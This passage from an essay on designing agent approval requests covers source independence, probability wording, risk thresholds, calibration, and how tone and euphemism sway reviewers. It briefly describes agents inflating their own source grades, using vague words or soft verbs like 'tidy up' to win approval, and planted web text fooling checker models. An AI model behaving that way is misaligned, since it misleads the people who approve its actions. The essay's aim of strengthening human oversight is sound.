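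$$\frac{P(H \mid r_1,r_2,r_3)}{P(\neg H \mid r_1,r_2,r_3)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(r_1 \mid H)}{P(r_1 \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(r_2 \mid r_1,H)}{P(r_2 \mid r_1,\neg H)} \times \frac{P(r_3 \mid r_1,r_2,H)}{P(r_3 \mid r_1,r_2,\neg H)}$$

The left side is the odds, after reading all three pages, that the price is right. The first fraction on the right is the odds before reading any of them, and each later fraction is how much one page changes the odds, given the pages already read.

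Suppose the odds that the price is $20 start out even. A page that did its own research has an 80% chance of saying $20 if that is the price and a 20% chance if it isn't, so each independent page that says $20 multiplies the odds by 4. Three of them bring the odds to 64 to 1, or about 98%. If the second and third pages copied the first, they would say $20 whether or not it was true, so the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%, no matter how many copies there are.

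Many cases fall in between. Suppose the second site copied the price but phoned the aquarium first, a check that would catch a mistake half the time. Its fraction is 1 divided by 0.5, or 2, which raises the odds to 8 to 1, or about 89%. How much a page should raise the odds depends on how likely it is that the page would have been different if the claim were false.

Agents also create false confirmation of their own. An agent may write "$20" in its notes, read the notes the next day and cite them as a second source. Two agents may report the same price because they run on the same model and remember the same outdated page. The links between files and their origins that Hossain and colleagues record could catch the first of these. Using the notation from their ledger, software could count two sources *a* and *b* as separate only if they share no recorded origin:

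$$\mathcal{L}(a) \cap \mathcal{L}(b) = \varnothing$$

This rule will sometimes reject independent sources, because the ledger records every input an agent might have used, but that is safer than accepting sources that aren't independent. The rule can't detect copying that happened elsewhere on the web. For that, the agent has to rely on clues such as identical wording, the same odd error or a link to the same press release. If it can't tell whether three pages are independent, it should describe them as "three pages, possibly from one origin", because three citations alone would suggest more support than it has.

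### Who should assign the grades

Letting the agent grade its own sources is the simplest design, since it has already read them, but it can bias the grades. The agent has a task to finish, and a request with well-graded sources is more likely to get approval, so it may grade too generously even without intending to deceive anyone. Training on past approvals could make the bias worse.

The Admiralty Code partly avoids this by dividing the work. One person grades the report, and an analyst who took no part in the grading usually decides how much weight to give it. But the person who grades it still sees both the source and the information, which may be one reason the field exercise produced so many matching pairs. An approval system could divide the work further:

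1. Ordinary software records the type of source. It can tell from the log whether a fact came from the user's message, a tool, a known official address or an unfamiliar site, and it needs no judgment by the agent.
2. The organization that runs the agent keeps a record of how often each source has proved right, by topic. Samet suggested something similar for the Army, with separate ratings for the different kinds of information a source supplies.
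3. A second model checks whether the quoted passage supports the claim and whether other evidence agrees. It sees neither the name of the source nor the agent's argument for the action.

Hiding the source's name in the third step stops the credibility grade from simply repeating the reliability grade. The reviewer then gets two judgments that rest on different evidence and can use each of them once. (Some passages will give the source away, so the separation won't be perfect.)

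Planted text on a web page could mislead the second model too. If the model comes from the same developer as the agent, it may also share the agent's false beliefs, in which case its agreement would confirm little. Most organizations will have no record for most websites. When there is no record, the right grade is the equivalent of F, and the software shouldn't let the agent replace it with a guess.

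The agent can still add a comment beside the grade, under its own name, with details of its search that the log may not make obvious, such as that it tried the official site first and found the page blank. It could also be allowed to lower a grade but not to raise one, since it gains nothing by making its own sources look worse.

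## Saying how sure the agent is

Even a claim with good sources can be wrong, so the agent also has to tell the reviewer how likely that is. People usually do this with a verbal probability, a phrase such as "likely" in place of a number. In 1951, a group of US intelligence officials discovered that these phrases are less clear than they seem.

In March 1951, US intelligence analysts issued an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other board members who had worked on the estimate. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, so they had agreed on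 the wording but not on whether an attack was more likely than not.

Kent responded with a chart of five terms and the odds each one stood for, such as 75% for "probable", give or take about 12 points. He reserved "possible", used without an adjective, for cases where nobody could estimate the odds. Some colleagues laughed at the chart. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought it gave language a bogus precision.

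### Two official scales

Intelligence services have since adopted charts like Kent's. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the scale for US analysts in its *Analytic Standards* (2015). NATO published a different one in 2016.

| Term | US range | NATO range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | (no such term) |
| Very unlikely (NATO: highly unlikely) | 5–20% | below 10% |
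| Unlikely | 20–45% | 10–40% |
| Roughly even chance (NATO: even chance) | 45–55% | 40–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 60–90% |
| Very likely (NATO: highly likely) | 80–95% | above 90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | (no such term) |

US analysts call an 85% chance "very likely", while NATO analysts call it "likely". A language model's training data presumably includes documents that follow each scale and far more that follow neither, so nobody can say which range of probabilities the model's "likely" refers to.

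### What readers think the words mean

Publishing a scale doesn't do much good if readers never look at it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each with a phrase such as "very likely". Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant by each phrase. The researchers varied where participants could find the official numbers.

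| Where the numbers were | Average overlap with the US range | Best estimates inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a box that appeared on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made a large difference. Just under half of the people with the link clicked it, and those who did used it for about two of the eight sentences. An approval screen that explains its terms behind a help icon will probably do no better. People also disagreed more about negative phrases than positive ones. Their best estimates had a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely".

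If the numbers help so much, the words may not be necessary. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Participants first saw NATO's scale. They then read that an analyst had judged it likely, or unlikely, that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (for some people, that half would die). The analyst gave the probability in words, in numbers or in both, and people estimated what the analyst meant. These are the results for the 902 who had seen the scale with its numbers:

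| What the analyst wrote | Best estimates inside NATO's range | People who answered about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| "likely" | 39.9% | 37.2% |
| "likely", with "60%–90%" | 69.0% | 9.0% |
| "60%–90%" | 69.2% | 5.8% |

Adding the word to the number made no difference. The result for words alone is very poor, because random answers would fall inside each 30-point range about 30% of the time. The median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, even though everyone had just read the definitions. Many people seem to have used 50% to mean "I don't know". Leaving them out brought both medians into the right ranges, but agreement was still lower with words than with numbers.

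Words did better in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, perhaps because the participants had signed up to hear about a research project and so took more interest. Numbers don't fully solve the problem either. About three in ten people gave a best estimate outside the range, even though it stayed on the screen while they answered.

Mandel and Irwin also point out that readers can misunderstand a range in brackets. In "likely (60–90%)", the range defines "likely", but a reader could easily mistake it for the analyst's own uncertainty about the event. An agent whose estimate is 85% should write "about 85%".

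### Hidden recommendations

Verbal probabilities can also push the reader toward a decision. "There is some chance the backup will work" and "it is doubtful that the backup will work" could both describe a 30% chance, but the first sounds like a reason to go ahead and the second like a reason to stop. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told it had "some possibility" of being effective as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probability.

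*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) tested whether a forecaster seems more credible using words or numbers. Participants read a story in which a financial adviser said that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so, and the reader followed the forecast and didn't invest. People found the adviser more credible for using the number if the stock then rose, and for using the word if it fell. For high probabilities, the format made no difference. The pattern appeared in both experiments, which had 258 and 601 participants.

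People probably heard "unlikely" as advice not to buy, and then judged the adviser by whether that advice turned out well. In the second experiment, people rated the low verbal forecast as clearer about what to do than about the probability, and the low numerical forecast as the reverse. Collins and Mandel conclude that experts should separate forecasts from advice, using numbers for the forecast and reasoned arguments for the advice. In an approval request, then, the agent shouldn't use "the transfer is unlikely to fail" as a recommendation. If the agent recommends the transfer, it should say so in a separate sentence.

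### Why analysts avoid numbers

The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages into two of its main product lines in 1976, according to a CIA article. Nearly four decades later, the US standard still called for analysts to use words. Analysts have several reasons for preferring words.

The most common objection to numbers is false precision, since a figure such as 70% can look calculated when it is one person's judgment. Members of a Canadian intelligence unit raised this objection when their director, Alan Barnes, introduced numbers such as "very unlikely (1/10)" between 2004 and 2011. According to Wintle and colleagues, Barnes reported that people got used to the numbers and paid closer attention to the judgments behind them. Giving a range, such as "60–80%", also deals with most of the problem because the analyst can choose how precise to be.

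In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst proposes replacing the US scale's seven probability bands with four broader ones. Of the thousands of assessments this analyst wrote or edited, only a tiny share used the scale. Broader bands would be easier to use, but they would discard information that some forecasters have. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters of similar events can distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability.

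Numbers are also harder to produce, and readers who are bad at arithmetic may misunderstand them. Dhami and Mandel (2020), in *Words or numbers?*, accept both points but argue that training and practice can reduce these problems, whereas the vagueness of words is inherent. Words also don't seem to solve the problem for less numerate readers, since in both of the large experiments above, less numerate participants agreed less with the official scales.

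People also choose vague words because they are harder to prove wrong. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, found that people used words strategically when they had an incentive to persuade. Someone who knows the chance is 57% but wants it to sound higher would have to lie to write "66%", but could write "probable", which can have the same effect on the reader without being false. An agent whose developers reward it for getting approvals would have the same incentive, which is a good reason for the approval form to require a number or an explicit "unknown".

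### Probability and confidence

How likely something is and how good the evidence is for that estimate are separate questions. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and we can be very confident in that figure. Someone who knows nothing about a new supplier might also put the chance of late delivery at 50%, but one phone call could change that estimate a lot.

Likelihood and confidence aren't entirely independent. The US National Intelligence University (NIU) gives the invented example of an analyst who thinks Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow and has moderate confidence in that judgment. That combination makes sense, but it wouldn't make sense to say that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade and have low confidence in that judgment, because such weak evidence can't justify near certainty.

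Readers easily confuse confidence with likelihood. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but putting them in separate sentences doesn't remove the problem. Irwin and Mandel (2023), in *Communicating Uncertainty in National Security Intelligence*, found that both intelligence analysts and non-experts consistently conflated the two, so that the probability term affected how they interpreted the confidence term.

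An approval request can state what an estimate is based on instead of using a label such as "moderate confidence". For example, an agent could write "2% chance of failure, from 10,000 earlier runs" or "2% chance of failure, the agent's guess after one test". The probability is the same, but a reviewer who reads the second version can see that another test would be worth waiting for. If the agent wrote "high confidence" and "low confidence" instead, some reviewers would think the labels described the chance of failure.

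### How small a risk is small enough

How precise the number must be depends on what is at stake. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder of old customer records that it believes nobody uses. Let *B* be the benefit if all goes well, *L* the loss if it doesn't, and *p* the chance of harm. If denying the request costs nothing, approving it is worthwhile on average when

$$(1-p)B - pL > 0$$

Rearranging this gives the highest acceptable chance of harm:

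$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

Suppose deleting the folder saves \$100 in storage, but losing records that somebody needs would cost \$50,000. The reviewer should approve only if the chance of harm is below 100 divided by 50,100, which is about 0.2%, or 1 in 500. The table applies this threshold to the terms on the US scale.

| Description of the deletion | Chance of harm | Average result of approving |
|---|---|---|
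| "Likely safe" | 20–45% | loss of \$9,920 to \$22,445 |
| "Very likely safe" | 5–20% | loss of \$2,405 to \$9,920 |
| "Almost certainly safe" | 1–5% | loss of \$401 to \$2,405 |
| "1 in 500 chance of harm" | 0.2% | about zero |
| "1 in 1,000 chance of harm" | 0.1% | gain of \$50 |

"Very likely safe" sounds reassuring even though the risk it describes is at least 25 times too high for this approval. No term on the US scale could justify approving, because the scale stops at 99%. NATO's "highly likely" covers everything above 90%, so it applies both to deletions the user should approve and to ones the user should clearly reject. Such scales suit forecasts of wars and elections, where a few percentage points rarely change the decision, but whether to approve a destructive action often depends on the difference between 99% and 99.9%.

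The formula leaves out the harm done by denying the action, which usually includes some delay. If that harm is worth *D*, the threshold becomes (*B* + *D*)/(*B* + *L*). A delay worth \$20 barely changes the answer here, raising the threshold from 0.20% to 0.24%. The formula also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a certain small one, so a business that couldn't survive losing \$50,000 should set a lower threshold. Only the user can say what the records are worth, so the agent can ask, or state the threshold that follows from the figures it assumed.

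Reducing the loss is often easier than improving the estimate. If the agent moves the folder to an archive for 90 days before deleting it, a mistake costs only \$500 of somebody's time, and the threshold rises to 100/600, or about 17%. "Almost certainly safe" is then good enough, and so is most of the "very likely" band. An agent that can't estimate a risk to within a fraction of a percent should look for a reversible version of the action before it asks for approval.

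### Whether the agent's own number is any good

An agent will give a number if someone asks for one. When a contributor to The Cipher Brief asked ChatGPT how likely a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine was, it replied "Possible (30–50%)". How useful such figures are depends on calibration, which is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent is well calibrated, about 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true.

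A standard way to score probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *f* is the forecast, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose an agent gives each of ten file transfers a 90% chance of success, and eight succeed. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81)/10 = 0.17. Answering 80% every time would have scored 0.16 and been perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't have helped the reviewer identify the two transfers to stop. An agent that gave 95% to the eight that succeeded and 20% to the two that failed would have scored 0.01. The Brier score improves both when forecasts are better calibrated and when they better separate successes from failures.

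The Brier score is a poor guide to rare disasters, though. If the true chance of harm is 1% and the agent says 0.1%, its expected score is worse by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.00008. Nobody would notice this difference in a test, but the understated risk would turn the \$50,000 deletion from a clear denial into an approval. Developers should therefore separately count how many of the agent's most confident claims were wrong.

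An agent's stated confidence may be too high. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, although most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. Approval requests often come late in a task, when this overconfidence would be greatest. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to test that on the kind of action the agent will ask about.

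Training may be part of the cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. They suggest telling the model how many points it will lose for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" scores 0, the model should answer only when its chance of error is below 10%. This is the approval threshold with *B* = 1 and *L* = 9.

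### From the model's confidence to the reader's

Even a model with useful information about its own uncertainty may fail to pass it on. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared the probability a model assigned internally to its answer with how likely people thought the answer was to be right after reading it and the model's explanation. People overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they saw the model's ordinary explanations. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal probabilities did.

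The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, so that low-confidence answers came with an admission of doubt. Both gaps narrowed. Much of the problem was therefore that the original explanations sounded about equally sure whether the model's confidence was high or low. Software with access to a tested internal probability should put it in the request rather than rely on the agent's prose. However, these experiments used questions with short, checkable answers. A model has no comparable internal probability for "deleting this folder will cause no harm", because that depends on facts about the company that the model may not have.

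The way an agent words its doubt also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI system. When the system expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less often and got more answers right. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. People still accepted some wrong answers, so expressing doubt reduces overreliance but doesn't eliminate it. Reviewers would also stop noticing the phrase if the agent attached it to everything, as they do with a warning that appears on every screen.

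### When there is no calibrated number

For most actions today, the agent won't have a probability that anyone has tested. It should instead report facts that a reviewer could use to form an estimate. The best are counts from tests and past cases.

Clean test results prove less than people tend to assume. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of thumb that after *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A trial run on 200 files with no errors therefore rules out failure rates above about 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below the 0.2% threshold for the \$50,000 deletion would take about 1,500 clean trials that resemble the real case. "Tested on 200 files, no errors" is much more informative than "tested successfully", because the reviewer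 can work out this limit from it.

Software should calculate past error rates from recorded evidence. A new version of the model may make the old rates obsolete. The rates also cover only the actions that reviewers approved, so if reviewers caught and denied the worst requests, the rates will understate how often the agent's requests are wrong.

Some risks have no relevant count at all. Kent's rule for "possible" is useful here: the agent should say that it can't estimate the chance, and leave out adjectives such as "remote" or "slight" that imply it has. ODNI also asks analysts to explain what causes the uncertainty and what new information would change their judgment. For the folder of customer records, the agent could report (with invented figures):

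- Nobody has opened these files in the past year, according to the access log. The log doesn't cover downloads through the old website.
- After 400 earlier deletions of this kind, people needed files back 6 times (1.5%).
- The company may have a legal duty to keep some of these records. The agent can't estimate how likely this is. The legal department's retention schedule would settle it.
- The agent can move the folder to an archive for 90 days instead of deleting it now.

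A rate of 1.5% is more than seven times the threshold for immediate deletion but far below the 17% threshold for archiving. The reviewer can approve archiving now and use the 90 days to check the retention schedule.

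## Keeping tone, length and polish from swaying the reviewer

Two requests to delete the same folder of customer records could contain the same facts and probabilities, but one could be written more smoothly and confidently than the other. The reviewer should ignore this difference, because language models write well whether or not they are right. Style sometimes sways readers anyway, although the evidence is stronger for some features of style than for others.

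### Why easily read text can seem truer

The usual explanation in psychology is that people tend to have met true statements more often than false ones, and familiar statements are easier to take in. Ease of reading is therefore a rough clue to whether a claim is true when someone can't check it. But clear type or skilled writing can make a false claim just as easy to read.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" were true. Some statements were in colors that were easy to see against a white background, such as blue, and others were in colors that were harder to see, such as yellow. The students judged the easy-to-see statements true more often. The effect was small (d = 0.13, about an eighth of a standard deviation), and it may not be real. Aktepe and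 Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, varied color contrast in two online studies. People read the high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. Combining these results with earlier ones also suggested that the effect is less robust than psychologists had thought.

The evidence that repetition sways people is much stronger. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* pooled 182 studies with 31,184 people and found that statements seem truer when people have seen them before (g = 0.37, after a correction for publication bias). Vogel, Silva and colleagues also cite research in which judgments of truth depended more on how easy a statement was to understand than on how easy it was to see. So the font of an approval request probably matters little. An agent repeating "routine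 cleanup" in the title, summary and recommendation is more worrying, though nobody seems to have tested repetition within a single request.

Making requests harder to read wouldn't help. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. When the question was in a hard-to-read font, more people noticed the trick, but fewer correctly answered a question with no trick in it. An approval screen with this effect would lower approval rates for both unsafe and legitimate requests. Even the benefit is doubtful. Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled 16 experiments and found no evidence that such fonts improve reasoning on a related test.

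### Planted errors in confident text

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested tone more directly in *Critical or Compliant?*. They had an AI model reason step by step about whether the behavior in each of 400 short moral scenarios, all with pictures, was acceptable. They left some of the reasoning unchanged and put one error in the rest. For an omission, they removed a step the verdict depended on and edited the text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they reversed a step so that it contradicted an earlier one. For an invented detail, they added something plausible that was in neither the picture nor the text.

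They also varied the tone by swapping a few words. Hedged versions used words like "might" and "perhaps", and confident ones used "definitely" and "without doubt". The versions barely differed in length. Each of 800 people read one text, said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system.

| Reasoning | People who flagged an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
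|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Omissions were by far the hardest to catch, presumably because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. This is a problem for approval requests, where the missing fact is often one that matters to the decision.

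People flagged an error in 50.4% of hedged texts, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, and the difference was largest for omissions. These figures appear to include the clean texts, because their average (about 46%) is close to the average of all four rows in the table (48%) and well below the average for the three kinds of error (58%). Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms. If so, confident wording makes readers less willing to object to anything, which is a different problem from making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad. In an approval setting, less willingness to object would raise approval rates for both sound and flawed actions, while worse judgment would narrow the gap between those rates.

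The task was also quite different from approving an action. Moral verdicts have no agreed right answer, the responses had no consequences, and the researchers asked readers directly whether there was an error. Approval screens usually don't include that question, so reviewers may catch fewer errors than these readers did. But reviewers can check some facts, such as whether a file exists, and tone may matter less when they can.

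### What trust ratings miss

A team that compared the confident and neutral versions by how much people said they trusted the system would have found no difference, because both averaged 2.70 out of 7. The hedged version averaged 2.56, which was not significantly lower.

People's trust ratings mostly depended on whether they agreed with the verdict (r = 0.82). Disagreement also affected their search for errors. They flagged 27% of clean texts when the verdict contradicted the benchmark's answer, but 4% when it matched. A user who wants a task finished already agrees with the agent's conclusion, and so may be inclined to accept the reasoning.

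The other reason is that average trust would rise only slightly even if many more readers missed an error. Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who missed the error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, and those who caught it gave 1.99, a difference of 1.13 points. Suppose confident wording makes 10 more readers in every 100 miss an error. Average trust should then rise by about 0.1 × 1.13, or 0.11 points. Even with 800 participants, the margin of error on each average was about 0.18 points, so a change that matters a great deal for safety would be too small to detect.

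People can also give higher ratings to a less accurate assistant. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model different instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy questions or work on emails with it. On a separate factual test in which a simulated user kept pushing back, a version told to put accuracy before agreement gave accurate answers 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for a version told to flatter and agree. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They rated the flattering version about the same as the ordinary one.

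The wording of a survey question matters too. In the wildlife experiment, according to Irons and colleagues, people trusted the AI's explanation no more than they trusted the original article. But those who saw the explanation had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, and they missed more of its errors. A survey about trust in the explanation alone would have shown no problem.

### Descriptions written by coding agents

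*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) studied approval in real work rather than ratings. It examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) from five coding agents. It measured features of each description, such as headings, lists and polite phrases, and compared the agents' results.

| Agent | Typical description | Accepted | Median time to a decision |
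|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Many headings and lists | 82.6% | about 1 minute |
| Cursor | Mostly plain text, polite | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | Long, with emojis | 59.0% | about 2 hours |
| Devin | Few headings or lists | 53.8% | about 9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | Long, with many code samples | 43.0% | 13 hours |

Reviews were faster for requests with more structured descriptions, but structure didn't guarantee acceptance, and reviewers accepted some poorly structured requests. Cursor came second, though its descriptions were mostly plain text.

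The data can't show that structure caused the speed, because the comparison is between five agents that differ in many other respects, not between two descriptions of the same change. Codex also made smaller changes, which are quicker to review. Watanabe and colleagues add that the type of task, the complexity of the code and each project's practices could explain the differences. A median of about a minute also leaves little time for reading, so many Codex users may have just accepted work they had requested moments earlier. Some of those acceptances could be mistakes, because a tidy description can misstate the change.

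Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli analyzed 80,000 pull requests in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026). A statement of what kind of feedback the author wanted predicted acceptance and reviewer engagement better than any other element of the description. This is another correlation, but the statement takes only one sentence to write. An agent could write "Please check whether the auditor needs individual rows" so the reviewer doesn't have to guess what to look at.

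### Same answer, different emphasis or length

*HoT* (2025), short for highlighted chain of thought, describes a method in which a model highlights the key facts in a question and in its own answer. In one experiment, 63 students each judged ten answers, and half of all the answers in the experiment were wrong. One group saw the highlights and the other saw the same answers without them, so only the appearance of the text differed.

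| Version | Time per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With highlights | 47 s | 84% | 45% |
| Without highlights | 62 s | 79% | 28% |

The highlights saved time, but the gap between the two acceptance rates shrank from 51 points to 39. By these figures, highlights would still increase the total number of correct judgments if fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong. That gain is a poor reason to use them in approval requests, where approving a bad action usually does more harm than refusing a good one. Their effect may depend on what they emphasize. The students saw highlights on facts the model had used to support its answer, whereas Hossain and colleagues' consequence-based screen highlights the steps that could reveal a problem.

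The evidence on length is less clear. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 people judge AI answers to 15 reasoning questions. They estimated from a fitted model that people caught 25% of wrong answers when the text was short (95% interval 13–42%), 54% when it was medium (36–71%) and 31% when it was long (17–49%). This result is too weak to justify a word limit, because the intervals are wide and only seven of the answers were wrong. Each length was therefore tested on only two or three wrong answers, and the medium ones may just have contained more obvious mistakes.

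Two other experiments found no effect of length, though neither varied length on its own. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), the difference in word count between two products' explanations didn't predict which product people chose (odds ratio 1.24, 95% interval 0.84 to 1.84). In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither the length nor the readability of a chatbot's answers predicted how far it persuaded people. But personalizing the answers also made them 21 words longer, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of length from that of personalization.

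### Softer words for the same action

The choice of verb has a better-documented effect. *Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2022) found that people judged an action more favorably when a softer term replaced a harsh one, such as "enhanced interrogation" for "torture". Describing the action in more detail reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Participants (1,906 in the journal version) also regarded both kinds of description as largely truthful. *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2025) reports that bribery and fraud also seemed less serious under softer names.

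An agent can use euphemisms, such as saying it will "tidy up" a folder, "sync" a file to an outside server or "streamline" a list of permissions. Its developer can't rely on the reviewer to object, because people don't treat this kind of wording as dishonest.

### Style rules for requests

These findings suggest five rules, none of which anyone has tested on its own in real approval requests.

| Rule | Closest test | What is inference |
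|---|---|---|
| Use fixed fields in a fixed order | Hossain and colleagues compared two layouts of the same facts, and the apparent benefit could be chance | That an empty field draws attention to an omission |
| Limit the number of words | Mixed results on length, from other tasks | Any particular limit |
| Use neutral verbs | Walker and colleagues tested judgments of actions | That softer verbs also raise approvals |
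| Leave out self-praise | Park and colleagues tested confident wording | That words like "thorough" act in the same way |
| Put facts and inferences in separate boxes | None with human readers | The whole benefit |

With fixed fields, software supplies the headings and the agent fills them in. Requests then look much the same, so polish no longer distinguishes them. A field such as "Not checked" also gives the reviewer a place to look for what is missing. A test of AI checkers by Park and colleagues gives some support for this. When they asked a model only whether the reasoning contained an error, it caught 31% of omissions. When they defined the three types of error for it, it caught 79%, and the false alarm rate stayed at 20%. People may also do better when they know what ought to be there, though the study didn't test this.

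A word limit should apply only to the agent's own prose, never to recorded facts. Otherwise, the agent could meet the limit by leaving out an inconvenient fact, and omissions are the kind of error people are worst at catching.

Neutral verbs such as "delete", "overwrite", "send" and "pay" describe what the action will do. "Wipe out" is as slanted as "tidy up", and would probably lead people to refuse some good requests. The agent should also give the number of files and the recipient's name, because detail weakens the effect of soft language. It can usually replace self-praise with the result behind it, such as test counts instead of "thoroughly tested".

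Instructing an agent to separate facts from inferences is not enough. Park and colleagues told a model to distinguish observation from inference, avoid unsupported claims and admit uncertainty, and the share of its reasoning with an error fell only from 23% to 19%. With 50 scenarios per prompt, that drop could easily be due to chance. It is safer for software to fill in the facts box from the log and for the agent to write only in the inferences box.

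A reasonable objection to all this is that good prose helps people find errors too. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), people judged an AI system's answers more accurately with longer written explanations than with concise ones. (Longer spoken explanations made them less accurate, so a request that an agent reads aloud should probably be short.) Clear writing also lowers the cost of checking, and a reviewer who has to decode a string of abbreviations may give up. The rules should therefore remove what makes a request persuasive and keep what makes it easy to understand. Here is one sentence from the request about customer records, written to persuade and then written to inform:

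- "A thorough check confirms that these legacy records are clearly no longer needed, so the agent will tidy them away and free up space."
- "The access log shows that nobody has opened these 3,200 customer records in the past year, so the agent infers that nobody needs them and asks to delete them."

Both are easy to read. The first uses "thorough", "confirms" and "clearly", which give the reviewer nothing to check. It also hides the deletion behind "tidy them away" and presents a guess about what people need as a finding. The second gives the evidence and marks the guess, so a reviewer who knows that the legal department consults these records every few years can see where the reasoning fails. The second is also five words longer, so a word limit alone would favor the first.

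## Setting out the case for and against, and when to show the recommendation

An agent can sway the reviewer, even in neutral prose, by giving only the reasons for the action it proposes. This happens easily because an agent that asks to delete a folder has already concluded that the folder should be deleted, and its explanation will usually repeat the reasons for that conclusion. A two-sided explanation gives arguments for and against an answer or action. The developer also has to decide whether the reviewer sees the agent's recommendation immediately or only after looking at the evidence and forming a view.

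### What one-sided reasons do

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested one-sided explanations with 1,626 people, before today's language models existed. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions right, about as well as the people did. Everyone who had its help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw reasons for the recommendation.

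On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words that supported its answer. The highlights made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The pattern was the same on the law questions but not on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

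Bansal and colleagues also tried showing reasons for the AI's second choice. In one version, they did this only when the AI was less confident than usual, so 25 of the 50 reviews in each set had a counter-argument, including 7 of the 8 that the AI got wrong. People agreed with the AI less often on those 25 reviews, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, so there is no clear sign that the counter-arguments helped them work out which recommendations to reject.

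### Five ways to explain the same answer

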